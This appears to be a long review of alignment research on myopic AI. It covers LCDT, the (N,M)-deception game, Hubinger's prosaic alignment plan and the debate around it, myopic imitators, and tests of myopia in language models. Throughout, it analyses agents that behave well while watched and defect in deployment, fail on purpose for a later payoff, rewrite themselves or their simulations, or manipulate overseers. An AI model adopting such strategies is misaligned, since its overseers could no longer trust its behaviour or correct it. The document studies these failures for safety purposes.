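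In the imitation problem, a human chooses a with probability ¼ and b with probability ¾, and the agent gets 1 if it makes the same choice, so it should choose b. In the approval problem, the designers want the agent to choose a. In one version, a fixed rule gives the agent 1 for a and 0 for b. In the other, the agent gives its answer to a human, who decides whether to approve it.

Another problem asks the agent for the answer that HCH would give. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Paul Christiano's idea of an idealised human who consults copies of themselves. If everyone consulted three new copies and the tree went ten levels down, the bottom level would have 59,049 people. Nobody can run this with real people, so a model would have to work out what they would have answered.

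Each of these problems has a second version in which the agent can first change its own algorithm. In the HCH problem, it can also rewrite the simulated people in its model, and a CDT agent has an incentive to do so. If its model of HCH answers b three quarters of the time, an honest imitator gets 0.75 on average. If the agent rewrites the simulated people so that they always answer b, it gets 1.

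Iterated imitation tests for deception. The agent plays n rounds and knows what the human will choose in all but the last. A match is worth 1 in each early round and 2n in the last. In the last round the human chooses at random, unless the agent has been wrong in every earlier round, in which case the human copies the agent. The two strategies are worth:

- matching from the start: (n − 1) + ½ × 2n = 2n − 1
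- failing on purpose until the last round: 0 + 2n = 2n

With five rounds, that is 9 against 10. The early failures are a sacrifice for a later gain, like the robot's trips to corner A, and CDT recommends them. An LCDT agent deletes the arrows from its early choices to the last human's decision, so it matches the human in every early round.

| Problem | What the designers want | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
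| Imitation | choose b | does so | does so |
| Approval by a fixed rule | choose a | does so | does so |
| Approval by a human | choose a | does so | is indifferent |
| Imitating HCH | give HCH's answer | does so | does so |
| Imitation or approval, with self-modification | leave itself alone | does so | is indifferent, so presumably does so |
| Imitating HCH, with self-modification | leave itself and its model alone | rewrites the model | is indifferent, so presumably does so |
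| Iterated imitation | match the human in the early rounds | fails on purpose | matches the human |
| (N,M)-deception | always defect | defects some of the time | always defects |

An LCDT agent sees no effect in modifying itself, and Shimi and Hubinger presumed that it would therefore do nothing, because that takes the least effort. The agent has no objection to modifying itself, so any small benefit that reached it by another route would be enough to make it do so.

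### Not knowing whether this is training

In the (N,M)-deception problem, an agent goes through N training nodes and then M deployment nodes, and at each one it cooperates or defects. It can't tell which node it is at and doesn't remember earlier ones. An overseer watches only the training nodes. Defecting at a training node gives 1 and ends the run, while defecting at a deployment node gives 4. Cooperating leads to the next node, and an agent that cooperates at every node gets 0.

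Take one node of each kind. An agent that can't tell the nodes apart has to defect with the same probability p at both, so its expected utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × p × 4 = 5p − 4p²

| Probability of defecting at each node | Expected utility | Chance of defecting in training | Chance of defecting unseen in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1.22 | 33% | 22% |
| 5/8 | 1.56 | 63% | 23% |
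| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The best fixed probability is 5/8. Shimi and Hubinger gave 1/3, which is the answer to the absent-minded driver, the puzzle they adapted. In that puzzle, a driver wants to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. The first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and missing both 1. If he takes an exit with probability p each time he reaches one, the expected value is 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which is highest at p = 1/3. Applying CDT to such problems is controversial, but with either set of payoffs the best probability is below 1, so the agent sometimes cooperates in front of the overseer and defects later.

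Shimi and Hubinger thought that the probability of defecting might approach 1 if deployment nodes greatly outnumbered training nodes, but with their payoffs it falls. With one training node and ten deployment nodes, the best probability is about 0.24. The agent then gets past the overseer 76% of the time and, with ten chances to defect in deployment, defects undetected at least once in about 71% of runs. Real deployment is probably more like this than like the case with one node of each kind.

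An LCDT agent deletes the arrow from its choice to the overseer, so it believes that what happens in training doesn't depend on what it does there. In deployment, it gets 4 for defecting and 0 otherwise. It therefore defects if it gives any probability to being in deployment, and the overseer sees this at the first training node. The earlier model, which gained 5 by misbehaving in deployment and lost 10 by misbehaving in training, behaved well if it thought the chance that it was in training was above one third. An LCDT agent with the same payoffs would ignore the loss, because the loss depends on a person's decision, and would misbehave even if it were 99% sure it was in training.

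An aligned agent would cooperate everywhere, but the problem assumes an agent whose goal already rewards defecting. No decision theory removes that goal. LCDT instead makes the agent defect in training too, where trainers can see it. Hubinger wrote in the comments that the aim was an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Trainers could then keep adjusting the agent until it behaved well in training, and its good behaviour would be real evidence of how it would behave in deployment. Good behaviour from a CDT agent is weak evidence because the agent may be waiting until deployment to defect.

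LCDT protects people only from concealment. The first defection in training could still do serious damage, even if everyone saw it. LCDT also doesn't give trainers a way to correct the goal they have uncovered. Shimi acknowledged this and said he didn't know how to do it.

### Variants that Shimi and Hubinger rejected

The original plan was to present several myopic decision theories, but the others turned out to be weaker than LCDT. LCDT[N] lets the agent count its influence through N other decisions before ignoring the rest. LCDT[0] is LCDT itself, and the theory approaches CDT as N grows. Even LCDT[1] brings back most of the problems that LCDT avoids. An LCDT[1] agent modifies itself in every problem that allows self-modification except plain imitation, fails on purpose in iterated imitation, and doesn't always defect in the deception problem because it counts its influence on the overseer.

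Symmetric CDT also deletes the arrows between other agents, as though everyone followed LCDT. An agent using it can't model HCH, in which people depend on each other's answers.

The Nash variants assume that other agents will do whatever hurts the agent most. Those others can react to what the agent does under Nash CDT but not under Nash LCDT. If the agent's task is to match somebody who can't react to it, that person does the most damage by choosing at random. The agent then expects ½ from either answer and has no reason to prefer one. Shimi and Hubinger also doubted that such a paranoid agent would get much done.

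### Asking somebody to open a door

In the human version of the approval problem, an LCDT agent may know exactly which answer the human wants, but it doesn't believe that giving the answer will affect what the human does. Shimi and Hubinger wrote that such an agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". Holtman added that if a person hands out the reward in a reinforcement learning task, every course of action looks equally good to an LCDT agent. The agent could still perform well if the reward came from a sensor or a program that nobody had tagged as an agent, and it would then have less reason to manipulate any bystanders.

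Shimi and Hubinger's solution was to use LCDT agents as simulators. An agent simulating HCH gets its utility from how well its answer matches HCH's. Its answer affects the match directly, not through anyone's decision, so LCDT doesn't delete any causal link the agent needs. The agent also has no reason to change the people it is simulating.

One commenter pointed out that this conflicts with the post's description of myopia as not planning ahead, because an agent imitating a far-sighted person has to think about the distant future. Shimi replied that the simulator and the person it simulates have different goals. The simulator considers long-term consequences only to work out what the person would do next, and it won't choose one answer to make the next one easier to predict. But if the simulated system is deceptive, the simulator will produce deceptive answers too. Shimi was less confident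 than Hubinger that HCH would be free of deception.

The post also suggests that such a simulator would be easier to understand than an opaque model trained to act like HCH, because it would contain an explicit model of HCH. Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, doubted this because he saw nothing to stop the agent's causal model from consisting of a question, one opaque function that computes HCH's answer, and an output. Shimi expected a competitive agent would have to model people in more detail, and that overseers would at least know which part of the causal diagram represented the person. Collman had similar intuitions but didn't think LCDT itself contributed much to them.

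### Which things count as agents

An LCDT agent avoids influencing something only if its diagram tags that thing as an agent. If it models a person as a collection of mechanical parts, none tagged as an agent, it deletes no arrows, and LCDT gives it no reason to avoid deceiving that person. One commenter imagined an agent that is certain it can't influence anybody but has found "some inputs to deterministic biological neural nets" that get it what it wants. The agent could treat its future self the same way, by changing a few logic gates in a processor. The reply was that the agent would have to know that it had split an agent into parts, and still believe it couldn't influence the whole.

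Shimi and Hubinger suggested several possible sources for the tags. Agency may be a natural abstraction, a concept that any good learner arrives at without help. Language models seem likely to acquire it, since they have to reproduce many texts about people and their intentions. Developers might also train a model to imitate how humans attribute beliefs and desires to things, which humans tend to do too readily, so the tags would be cautious. They also hoped that finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for inferring what influences what, would help find the structure in the first place.

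An agent can still manipulate people if it tags too few things as agents, but tagging too many leaves it able to do hardly anything. For example, if it tags a thermostat, it no longer sees a reason to adjust the thermostat to warm a room.

Holtman raised a more basic difficulty. A machine-learned diagram might represent a large part of the surroundings, including the conveyor belts, the vases and the people, as one node. Somebody would have to split that node before the tags could work. He still thought that imperfect tags would suppress some kinds of manipulation, which seems right. But LCDT would then only reduce risk, whereas myopia was originally attractive because it might rule deception out.

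### Influence that goes round people

Even with perfect tags, an agent can change what a person's decision leads to. In Collman's example, a person is about to press button A or button B, and an LCDT agent swaps the wires so that each button does what the other used to do. The swap changes only the result of the decision, so it involves no arrow into the decision itself.

Shimi hadn't considered this case. At first he thought it counted as open misbehaviour, because the agent doesn't believe that hiding the wires would change what anybody does. Collman agreed that the agent wouldn't spend effort on hiding them, but said it wouldn't try to reveal them either. If trainers penalise every case of rewiring they notice, only the cases they can't notice will remain. The result is much like deception, although no agent intended to deceive.

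The agent also ignores harm that reaches it through other agents. Collman argued that it would accept an arbitrarily bad outcome of that kind for a tiny gain by another route. For example, it might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its future self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger was content with this because the agent would do the same in training, where people could see it and correct it. Collman replied that such an agent would behave unacceptably under almost any goal, so it wasn't clear how trainers would find one that consistently did the right thing. Hubinger thought that imitating HCH avoided the problem because HCH wouldn't delete itself.

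Another commenter worried that a hostile agent could simulate 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and reward them for some particular action. If the LCDT agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, it should expect to be in a simulation. A reward worth a little more than a thousandth of what is at stake in the real task would then be enough to change its choice. The cut doesn't help, because a simple program that checks the agent's action can hand out the reward, and no sensible test would classify that program as an agent. Hubinger and Xu had wanted a decision theory that ignores this kind of uncertainty about one's own position, which LCDT does not do.

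### The prior and longer plans

LCDT allows long-term plans that don't depend on influencing agents. Shimi and Hubinger gave the example of an agent that takes the first step towards a paperclip factory. It can't influence whether its later self continues the work, but its prior may still lead it to expect this. If the foundations cost 1 and the finished factory is worth 10, the agent lays the foundations when it thinks its later self is more than 10% likely to do the rest. This only works if the foundations' effect on the finished factory doesn't go through an agent's decision.

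One commenter saw a dilemma in choosing the agent's prior over its own future actions. If designers fix the prior so that the agent expects to do nothing after the present moment, it never starts a plan with several steps, but it also can't gather background knowledge or think a problem through, since those take several steps too. If the agent expects to go on choosing in roughly the same way, it can think a problem through, but it can also plan for the long term. Shimi agreed with this description and said he didn't know where the prior should come from. He accepted that this was a problem for agents that solve tasks directly, and again relied on simulation, where the agent can represent somebody else's long chain of thought.

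Holtman had noticed that the definition doesn't specify which past events the prior may take into account. He thought designers could adjust this to trade effectiveness against the suppression of manipulation. He expected an LCDT agent's planning to be "hugely impaired" on the usual reinforcement learning benchmarks, to a degree that would depend partly on the prior.

Holtman also tried to show that a badly chosen prior could bring deception back. In his example, an agent with a stronger shot to the left is about to shoot at a goal from close range, and the goalkeeper has to pick a side before seeing the ball move. Under the prior, the agent usually shoots left, so the goalkeeper in the planning model usually dives left, and the agent shoots right to exploit this.

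Shimi pointed out that the goalkeeper moves at the same time as the agent. The causal diagram therefore has no arrow from the shot to the dive for LCDT to delete, and the agent chooses as a CDT agent would. Holtman agreed and added a correction to the comment. The prior matters only if the game repeats and the goalkeeper learns from earlier shots.

Some invented numbers show how the corrected version could work. Suppose the agent scores half the time if both go left, 30% of the time if both go right, and 90% of the time if they go opposite ways:

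| Goalkeeper in the planning model | Shoot left | Shoot right | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dives left 80% of the time, because the prior favours left | 0.58 | 0.78 | right |
| Dives left 50% of the time, because the prior is random | 0.70 | 0.60 | left |

Holtman recommended a random prior, since it removes the advantage of doing something unexpected. Shimi hardly considered the behaviour deceptive, because the shot shows what the agent wants. Holtman conceded that "deceptive" might better describe planting a false belief and exploiting it later. The example still shows that an LCDT agent can exploit what people already expect of it. Holtman concluded that LCDT is a useful but imperfect tool against deception, about as good as a time limit or heavy discounting.

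### The burnt kite

Collman's main objection was that the planning model is inconsistent. In one example, you are flying a kite, and an LCDT agent can either remark on the weather or burn the kite. You can move the kite left, move it right, or gesture angrily, but only the last is possible once the kite is gone. If the agent's prior gives a 10% chance to burning the kite, then while considering burning it, the agent must still believe there is a 90% chance you will have all three options. So it must believe either that burning the kite does nothing, or that the kite is gone and you are probably still flying it.

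Almost any action with real effects changes what somebody can do later. Collman therefore argued that an LCDT agent must believe either that its actions have no effects or that the world is inconsistent. The form of the inconsistency depends on how the causal diagram is drawn, because diagrams that are equivalent before the agent deletes an arrow can differ afterward. For example, if the kite's existence is inferred from your ability to fly it, the agent believes the kite survives the fire, but if it is inferred from whether the agent burned the kite, the agent believes the kite is gone.

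Hubinger accepted the inconsistency. It appears only when the agent chooses, so it doesn't interfere with learning, and he didn't see what harm it would do to an agent that simulates HCH. Holtman pointed out that the calculation wouldn't break down, because a causal model returns some score for every action. The model would predict something strange, such as a person miming with a rope that isn't attached to a kite. The resulting choices might still not be sensible, and he compared that risk to any other case of putting garbage into a calculation.

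Collman suggested adding a node directly after the agent's decision to represent how that decision changes other people's options, and treating the node as an agent. This would remove the contradiction, but the original agent would then think that most of its actions have very little effect.

His objection is more serious for the simulation of HCH, because simulation was supposed to make up for everything else LCDT agents can't do. To simulate efficiently, an agent has to decide how to build and adjust the simulation. An accurate simulation of thousands of people seems certain to contain parts that count as agents, and the LCDT agent will misjudge any adjustment that works through them. If the simulation behaves exactly like a group of people and none of it counts as an agent, the test for agents is probably missing something.

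Hubinger said this was a real concern. He expected an LCDT agent to try to simulate people without creating agents, which might be safer, but he said this might be impossible to do efficiently. To manage it, an agent would have to break its own decision into smaller computations and know which of them to treat as agents. He noted that every theory based on CDT has this difficulty and hoped finite factored sets would help. Collman suggested letting an LCDT agent influence only certain other LCDT agents, but doubted it would work.

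Someone else asked why an agent clever enough to build a causal model wouldn't notice the missing arrows and put them back. Hubinger answered that the agent knows about the arrows and ignores them when it chooses. To abandon LCDT, it would have to choose to modify itself, and LCDT never gives it a reason to do that. CDT is less stable, since a CDT agent will rewrite itself to take one box if it learns of Newcomb's problem in time. But Hubinger's answer assumes that only the agent's own choices could change it, and further training could also put the arrows back, particularly if an agent that uses them scores better.

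### Checking a model for LCDT

LCDT gives an overseer something more definite to look for than "short-sighted reasoning". Shimi and Hubinger suggested that, with a stronger version of the theory that handles the tags properly, an overseer might be able to check whether a model chooses by a procedure like LCDT and whether the tagged causal diagram it uses is acceptable. They called this a weak form of ascription universality, Christiano's term for an overseer's ability to grasp whatever a model knows. Failing the check would not show that a model was dangerous, because it could be myopic in some other way. As an alternative to inspection, they suggested building LCDT on top of a world model that a system had already learned.

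No one had a method for either check in 2021. An overseer would need to find the causal diagram inside a trained network, if the network has anything like one, then confirm that every agent in it is tagged, that the arrows into those agents' decisions play no part in the choice, and that the prior doesn't support long-term plans. Shimi distinguished a literal LCDT agent, which would have an explicit causal model, from a system that merely behaves like one. He was much less sure what the second kind would look like inside, and ordinary training seems more likely to produce that kind.

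LCDT specifies more clearly than Hubinger's 2019 stop-gradient which paths must be missing. But because it relies on tags, an overseer again has to judge how well the model understands people, which Hubinger had wanted to avoid. A model could follow LCDT perfectly and still manipulate its overseer if its diagram represented the overseer as a collection of cells rather than as an agent.

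## Late 2021 to 2023: could a myopic system do useful work, and why the research thinned out

Shimi and Hubinger had described an agent with no motive to deceive, and their critics doubted it could get much done. In November 2021, Hubinger argued in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* that a myopic system could do everything people want from an advanced AI. "Prosaic" means built with current machine learning methods. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk who was more pessimistic about those methods. Hubinger wasn't optimistic about humanity's chances either, but he thought he could describe a path to success with no fundamental obstacle.

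### A plan that works like induction

The plan has eight steps:

1. Find a simple class of agents that can do whatever people need from an advanced AI but never deceive anyone. Hubinger's best guess was myopic agents, which care only about their next action.
2. Develop a way to tell whether a model belongs to this class, perhaps with transparency tools that show the basic structure of its reasoning.
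3. Design a training procedure that keeps a model in the class after every update.
4. Use the tools very early in training, before the model is capable of deception, to get a first model that belongs to the class.
5. Continue training from there on any task.
6. Test the model on many examples and retrain it wherever it fails.
7. Persuade the leading AI company to train its systems this way, and expect other companies to copy it.
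8. Use these systems to help design their successors and to end the period in which smaller developers could still build a dangerous AI.

The tools only have to confirm that a harmless model is still harmless after the next update. They never have to recognise a model that is already deceptive, a task Hubinger thought would run into fundamental obstacles. This partly answers his 2020 warning that a model might learn to pass an inspection for myopia without being myopic, because a model in the class has no motive to fool the inspector. Testing also becomes informative again, as Hubinger had hoped it would with LCDT.

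The weakness of an inductive plan is that every update must keep the model in the class. If each update has a 99.99% chance of doing so, the chance that 10,000 in a row all succeed is only 37%. A model that leaves the class may not become deceptive straight away, so a later check could still catch it, but the tools were not designed to handle a model that has become deceptive.

Hubinger guessed that the tools would be the hardest part, followed by persuading the leading company. Yudkowsky thought the difficulty came much earlier, in the claim that a useful myopic agent exists at all. He compared the rest of the plan to mice discussing what they will do once the cat has a bell on.

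### Where the far-sighted reasoning happens

Yudkowsky asked whether a myopic system could perform a "pivotal act", a use of AI large enough to end the danger from everyone else's AI projects. His example was designing a nanosystem, a machine built at the scale of molecules. Such a design is only good if the machine behaves as intended for hours or days after somebody builds it. Yudkowsky argued that whatever produces the design is far-sighted, even if its parts are short-sighted, just as a computer can model the future although its transistors contain no models of it.

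A commenter called TekhneMakre described a kind of conservation law, and Yudkowsky endorsed the description. If an AI's plans reliably have specific, far-reaching consequences, then somewhere the AI must have reasoned about those consequences. Turner later gave an example. If one of two roads to the store may be closed and you want to be sure of arriving, your plan has to respond differently depending on which road is closed. Similarly, a plan that works despite many hidden problems has to respond to each of them.

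Hubinger agreed with all of this but said it had no bearing on myopia as he used the word, which was about what a model is trying to achieve. A model that imitates HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, would use all its planning ability to produce the answer closest to the one HCH would give. As Shimi had said of LCDT simulators, it would consider the distant future only to work out that answer.

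An invented example illustrates the disagreement. A dispatcher asks a model how to get medicine to a village tomorrow. The highway takes 2 hours, or 6 if snow closes the pass, and the chance of that is 30%. The back road always takes 3 hours. The model could also recommend the back road and add a false warning about a rival planning program, to make the dispatcher rely on it for the next hundred trips.

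| Answer | Average time tomorrow | Good trips out of the next hundred | Chance that a human planner would give this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3.2 hours | 60 | 9% |
| Back road | 3 hours | 70 | 90% |
| Back road, with the false warning | 3 hours | 90 | 1% |

A far-sighted model that cares about deliveries maximises the third column, so it lies. An imitator maximises the last column, so it gives the honest answer. It still has to work out the travel times to fill in that column, because the planner's answer depends on them. The conservation law and Hubinger's distinction both hold, because the imitator predicts what will happen on the road tomorrow but doesn't count the ninety good trips as a reason to lie.

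The example also shows two drawbacks of imitation. A model that imitates the planner will recommend the back road even if it has information that a bridge there has collapsed, as long as the planner would not know this. It will also produce false statements about a rival if the planner is someone who would lie about one.

The commenter dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, focused on this second problem. Hubinger said that a good imitation of a deceptive process would obviously deceive people, and that the solution was to imitate something that wouldn't.

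dxu replied that the ability to deceive and the ability to plan come from the same kind of reasoning. An imitation that is accurate enough to be useful will include both, and a cruder one will lose both. Separating the planning people want from the planning they don't want would take a filter as complicated as human values, and dxu didn't think myopia was nearly complicated enough to do it. On this view, adding an imitator is like adding gears to a perpetual motion machine. The impossible part becomes harder to find, but it is still there.

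Hubinger's position doesn't need such a filter as long as an honest and capable process exists. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had predicted that the argument would reach this point. He expected Yudkowsky to say that the far-sightedness was now inside HCH, and that HCH was therefore either dangerous or, more realistically, too weak. Replacing HCH with something both capable and safe might be about as hard as the original problem.

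Hubinger partly agreed. He did not think HCH was dangerous, but he suspected that imitating it would not be enough for a pivotal act. He proposed giving the myopic model a more powerful objective, such as finding the hypothesis with the highest product of HCH's prior (how plausible HCH finds it before seeing the data) and the probability it gives the data. Suppose HCH gives two hypotheses priors of 0.2 and 0.05, and they give the observed data probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1. The products are 0.002 and 0.005, so the model outputs the second hypothesis, even though HCH initially found it less plausible. The model uses HCH's judgments of plausibility but does the searching and fitting that HCH can't. Hubinger thought this objective was safe for a myopic optimizer but unsafe for any other kind.

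The nanosystem is harder than the medicine delivery because no planner's answer is already known. To predict what thousands of people would invent together, the imitator has to do much of the inventing itself. Donald Hobson suggested dividing the work between a computer and human engineers. The computer would search every arrangement of 100 atoms in a box one nanometre wide for the one that transfers torque most efficiently, then search for the smallest working logic gate. The engineers would use the gates to copy an existing processor design at a smaller scale, and they would do all the long-term planning. This satisfies the conservation law, but the engineers would limit the speed of the work, and the AI would be doing something much narrower than Hubinger had promised.

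### Copies that are nearly right

Edouard Harris, another participant, restated the plan using a trustworthy person called Bob. A simulation of Bob that ran a million times faster than a person thinks would have a million years to solve alignment in one calendar year. Nobody can simulate Bob's brain, but a company could train a model to respond as Bob does and run the model instead. Yudkowsky objected that nobody would get a faithful copy until long after less careful people had built a dangerous AI, and that imperfect copies would become lethal once they did vast amounts of work.

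Hubinger thought this objection to plain imitation was fair. A model that behaves like Bob in training probably has some other goal that happens to produce similar behaviour. He wanted a model that is actually trying to match what Bob, with all his copies, would do.

Richard Ngo doubted that training would produce a myopic model. A model that imitates HCH has to do HCH's long-term planning, so he thought it would more naturally end up with HCH's long-term goals than with the goal of imitating HCH. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would probably fail, which is why his plan includes the transparency tools. Ngo then asked why a myopic model should be easier to get than one that obeys people.

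Hubinger gave two reasons. First, people already know how to build myopic optimizers if performance doesn't matter, while nobody knows how to build an obedient one at any level of ability. Ngo asked which myopic optimizers he meant, and nobody answered in the thread. Second, LCDT showed that specifying myopia is no more complicated than specifying what an agent is, and Hubinger expected to find something simpler. This reason is more substantial, but it assumes that LCDT works. Joe Collman, who had raised the burnt-kite problem in August, said he still expected LCDT to be "too broken to do anything useful".

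Yudkowsky also asked what would stop an imitator from acquiring more computing power in order to imitate better. Hubinger proposed a goal that concerns only the model's own actions, together with a stable understanding of which events count as its actions. He cited a proof by Turner that the general tendency for goals to favour gaining power disappears when the goals concern histories of actions and observations instead of states of the world. That result applies to goals as a group, and a particular goal about outputs can still match a goal about the world, as Demski's paperclip example had shown.

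### Counting the bits

*How complex are myopic imitators?* (February 2022), which Vivek Hebbar wrote with Hubinger as mentor, took up Ngo's question of what training would tend to find. Hebbar assumed that training picks at random among all the short programs that fit the data perfectly, with a strong preference for shorter ones. Each additional bit of length roughly halves a program's chance of being picked, so a program that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely.

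The post begins with a definition that would help an overseer in the medicine example. It applies to a model that generates several candidate answers and uses evaluators to choose between them. An evaluator is a "decision point" if the thing it picks might become the model's final output, and the model is myopic if no decision point uses long-term consequences. An evaluator inside the model's simulation of a human can still use them, because it only helps predict what the human would say, so the definition allows exactly what Hubinger wanted to allow. Hebbar acknowledged that the definition stops working if a network doesn't keep candidate answers separate from other information, which may well be true of real networks.

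A myopic imitator could be very short. A model that has learned about the world from a large amount of text must already contain a function that predicts how people respond, so the imitator only has to call it with a description of the person and the question. The call is shorter if the rest of the model uses the function often, because the function's internal name gets about one bit longer each time its frequency of use halves.

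A program that gets some training answers wrong has to store corrections. Suppose an imitator takes 50 bits and a deceptive program takes 70. If both fit the training data, the imitator is about a million times more likely. But if the imitator gets six training answers wrong and each correction takes 5 bits, its total is 80 bits, and the deceptive program is about a thousand times more likely. A network that needs many corrections might also build a deceptive program to supply them.

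Among the programs Hebbar compared, myopic imitators usually did best. Of the top two, one straightforwardly imitated humans, though it sometimes did worse than other programs because it couldn't exploit the training measure as they could. The other predicted the training set and generalised terribly in some cases, so being myopic did not make it useful.

Hebbar put the detailed comparison in a separate document, behind a scrambled link that simple web crawlers can't follow, to avoid making deceptive programs more likely by publicizing them. In the theory, a program made of four 15-bit parts takes 60 bits to specify. If people write about it online until it is one of the trillion best-known things in the world, a model can refer to it in about 40 bits, which makes it a million times more likely. A reader of *How complex are myopic imitators?* warned that splitting the article had probably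 made it much less accessible.

Hebbar was "quite confident" that the assumptions do not hold for current networks, and presented the method as more valuable than the result. That seems right, because the comparison answers Ngo only for a hypothetical kind of training, and only for the programs that were compared.

### From imitating HCH to predicting people

A year later, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considered a different system, a language model that only predicts what text will appear in the world. The user describes a situation and reads the model's prediction of what people in it would write. Ideally, these are skilled people working on a hard problem without powerful AIs around.

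This has the same limit as the medicine example. If nobody in the described situation could plausibly solve the problem, the model will predict failure even if it could solve the problem itself. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it appeared to attempt one. Prompting for a more impressive result is risky, because a model asked to predict an astonishing breakthrough may infer that a hostile superintelligence wrote it. Hubinger's advice to imitate only honest processes is hard to follow when the model infers for itself who is writing.

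The main reason they gave for expecting a predictor not to be deceptive was that its goal is simple. Deceptive alignment is most likely when the intended goal is much harder to specify than some simple long-term goal. "Satisfy human preferences" is very hard to specify, even for a model that knows all the facts about the world, but "predict the next piece of text" is easy if the model also has a simple, fixed idea of where its text comes from.

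Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues used myopia as a supporting argument against deception arising in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pre-training rewards only the next prediction, while deception requires caring about something later, so gradient descent would have to add that concern as an extra step. But they cautioned that a model needs to represent long-term planning to predict people, and training might repurpose that machinery for the model's own goals. They thought this especially likely if developers went on to fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning.

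The 2023 argument therefore relies on myopic training making far-sighted cognition less likely, whereas the 2021 plan relied on someone verifying that the cognition was myopic. The 2023 argument does not use LCDT. The authors still hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, could rule out any remaining danger, and they thought theory alone could not settle how a model turns its knowledge of the world into predictions.

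### When the posts stopped

The tag pages on LessWrong give a rough record of the decline. LessWrong's *Myopia* page, which also covers posts from the Alignment Forum, listed 40 posts in late July 2026. One of them, from 2009, is about people who fail to act on their intentions. The rest are distributed as follows:

| Year | Posts | What they were mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | Demski's sequence, replies to it, and inspecting models for myopia |
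| 2020 | 6 | training proposals, and criticism of myopic training |
| 2021 | 6 | open problems, LCDT, causal models |
| 2022 | 8 | myopic imitators, and the first tests on language models |
| 2023 | 6 | language models, oracles, and how far-sightedness could arise |
| 2024 | 0 | |
| 2025 | 3 | the training method MONA |
| 2026, to July | 0 | |

The number of posts stayed between six and eight a year from 2020 to 2023, then none appeared for fourteen months after *Non-myopia stories* in November 2023. The subject changed before the number fell. After LCDT, most posts were about how existing language models behave or used myopia only in passing, and few were attempts to define a myopic reasoner.

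Volunteers apply the tags, so the count is only approximate. Hubinger's November 2021 plan and "Conditioning Predictive Models" aren't on the list. LessWrong's log of when people applied the tag runs to late 2023 and includes at least three posts that are no longer on the list. But the gap is too large for a few mislabelled posts to explain, and LessWrong already listed the same 40 posts in mid-December 2025.

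None of the main participants seems to have published an explanation of why the work thinned out. They described several obstacles at the time but did not present any of them as a reason for giving up.

One reason the research thinned out was the lack of an agreed definition. Demski had said that any definition was too hasty. Hebbar wasn't sure whether LCDT was myopic in the same sense as the time-limited agents in the 2022 analysis. Hubinger said in November 2021 that LCDT was less natural than he would like because it has to specify what an agent is, and that he did not expect the final answer to look much like it. He was working on a replacement and expected finding one to be among the easiest parts of his plan, but he doesn't seem to have published a finished version.

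The lack of tools for inspecting a model's reasoning was at least as serious a problem. Hubinger had considered these tools the hardest part of the plan. A researcher who tested language models for myopia in 2022 wrote that inspecting their reasoning directly would be ideal, but that the techniques did not seem ready. Without them, an overseer with a perfect definition still could not have told whether a particular model was myopic.

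Critics raised the question of usefulness more than the researchers did. Quintin Pope expected companies to adopt whatever performed best, and he thought even a small performance loss from myopic training would make voluntary adoption implausible. Hubinger replied that alignment is part of good performance in any practical application. But he suspected that imitating HCH was too weak, and his later proposal has a similar limit.

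The other two explanations are inferences from timing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and companies were soon competing to sell assistants fine-tuned with human feedback, usually through reinforcement learning. Hubinger's group had singled out this fine-tuning stage as the one most likely to undo the benefits of myopic pre-training. Researchers in 2023 could therefore no longer assume that the most important models were pure predictors, and they could test real assistants instead of reasoning about imaginary agents. This fits the change of subject in 2022 and 2023, but it can't explain why theoretical work had already slowed before ChatGPT.

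The researchers also moved to other work. Hubinger's 2023 study with Treutlein and Hudson, who had worked on forecasters that influence their own outcomes, was mainly about prediction. Only a handful of people had worked on defining myopia, so one or two of them changing interests would have been enough to slow the research considerably. The missing definition and tools are the best-supported explanation for why the theory stalled, and the small size of the group probably explains why nobody took it up again.

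The idea outlasted the research programme. Carlsmith's 2023 *Scheming AIs* includes a section on how useful AIs with short-term goals could be for alignment work, the question Hubinger and Yudkowsky had argued about. All three tagged posts from 2025 are about MONA, which shortens the training horizon and does not require anyone to verify the model's internal reasoning.

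## 2022 to 2025: tests of short-sightedness in language models

Once large language models were available, researchers could test real systems for myopia instead of imagining a myopic agent, but they first had to decide what would count as short-sighted. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a short-sighted model might be one that ignores later tokens in its own answer. It might also be one that ignores later conversations, or one that merely states a preference, when asked, for a small reward now over a large one next month.

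The argument that short-sighted models have no reason to deceive depends on their not caring about later conversations, since one conversation with a chatbot is roughly one episode. Most tests instead examined later tokens or stated preferences, which are easier to measure.

### What next-token training rewards

janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, distinguished three kinds of myopia and asked which of them pre-training encourages:

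| Kind of myopia | What it means | Does pre-training encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | The model never thinks about the future | No, because thinking ahead helps to predict the next token |
| Value myopia | The model cares only about the accuracy of its next prediction | No, because training also shapes early computation to help later predictions |
| Consequence-blindness | The model ignores the effects of its output | Yes, if the training text doesn't depend on what the model writes |

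Cognitive myopia is much stricter than what Hubinger wanted. A model that predicts the next move in a chess game has to consider the likely replies, and the models he wanted to imitate HCH were also supposed to reason about the distant future.

Language models lack value myopia because of how they are built. Most are transformers, in which the computation at each token can use results stored at earlier tokens. When training corrects the prediction at token 20, it also adjusts the computation at token 5. The network therefore learns to store information at token 5 that will be useful later, even if this makes the prediction at token 5 slightly worse. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites evidence that models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as the name appears, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

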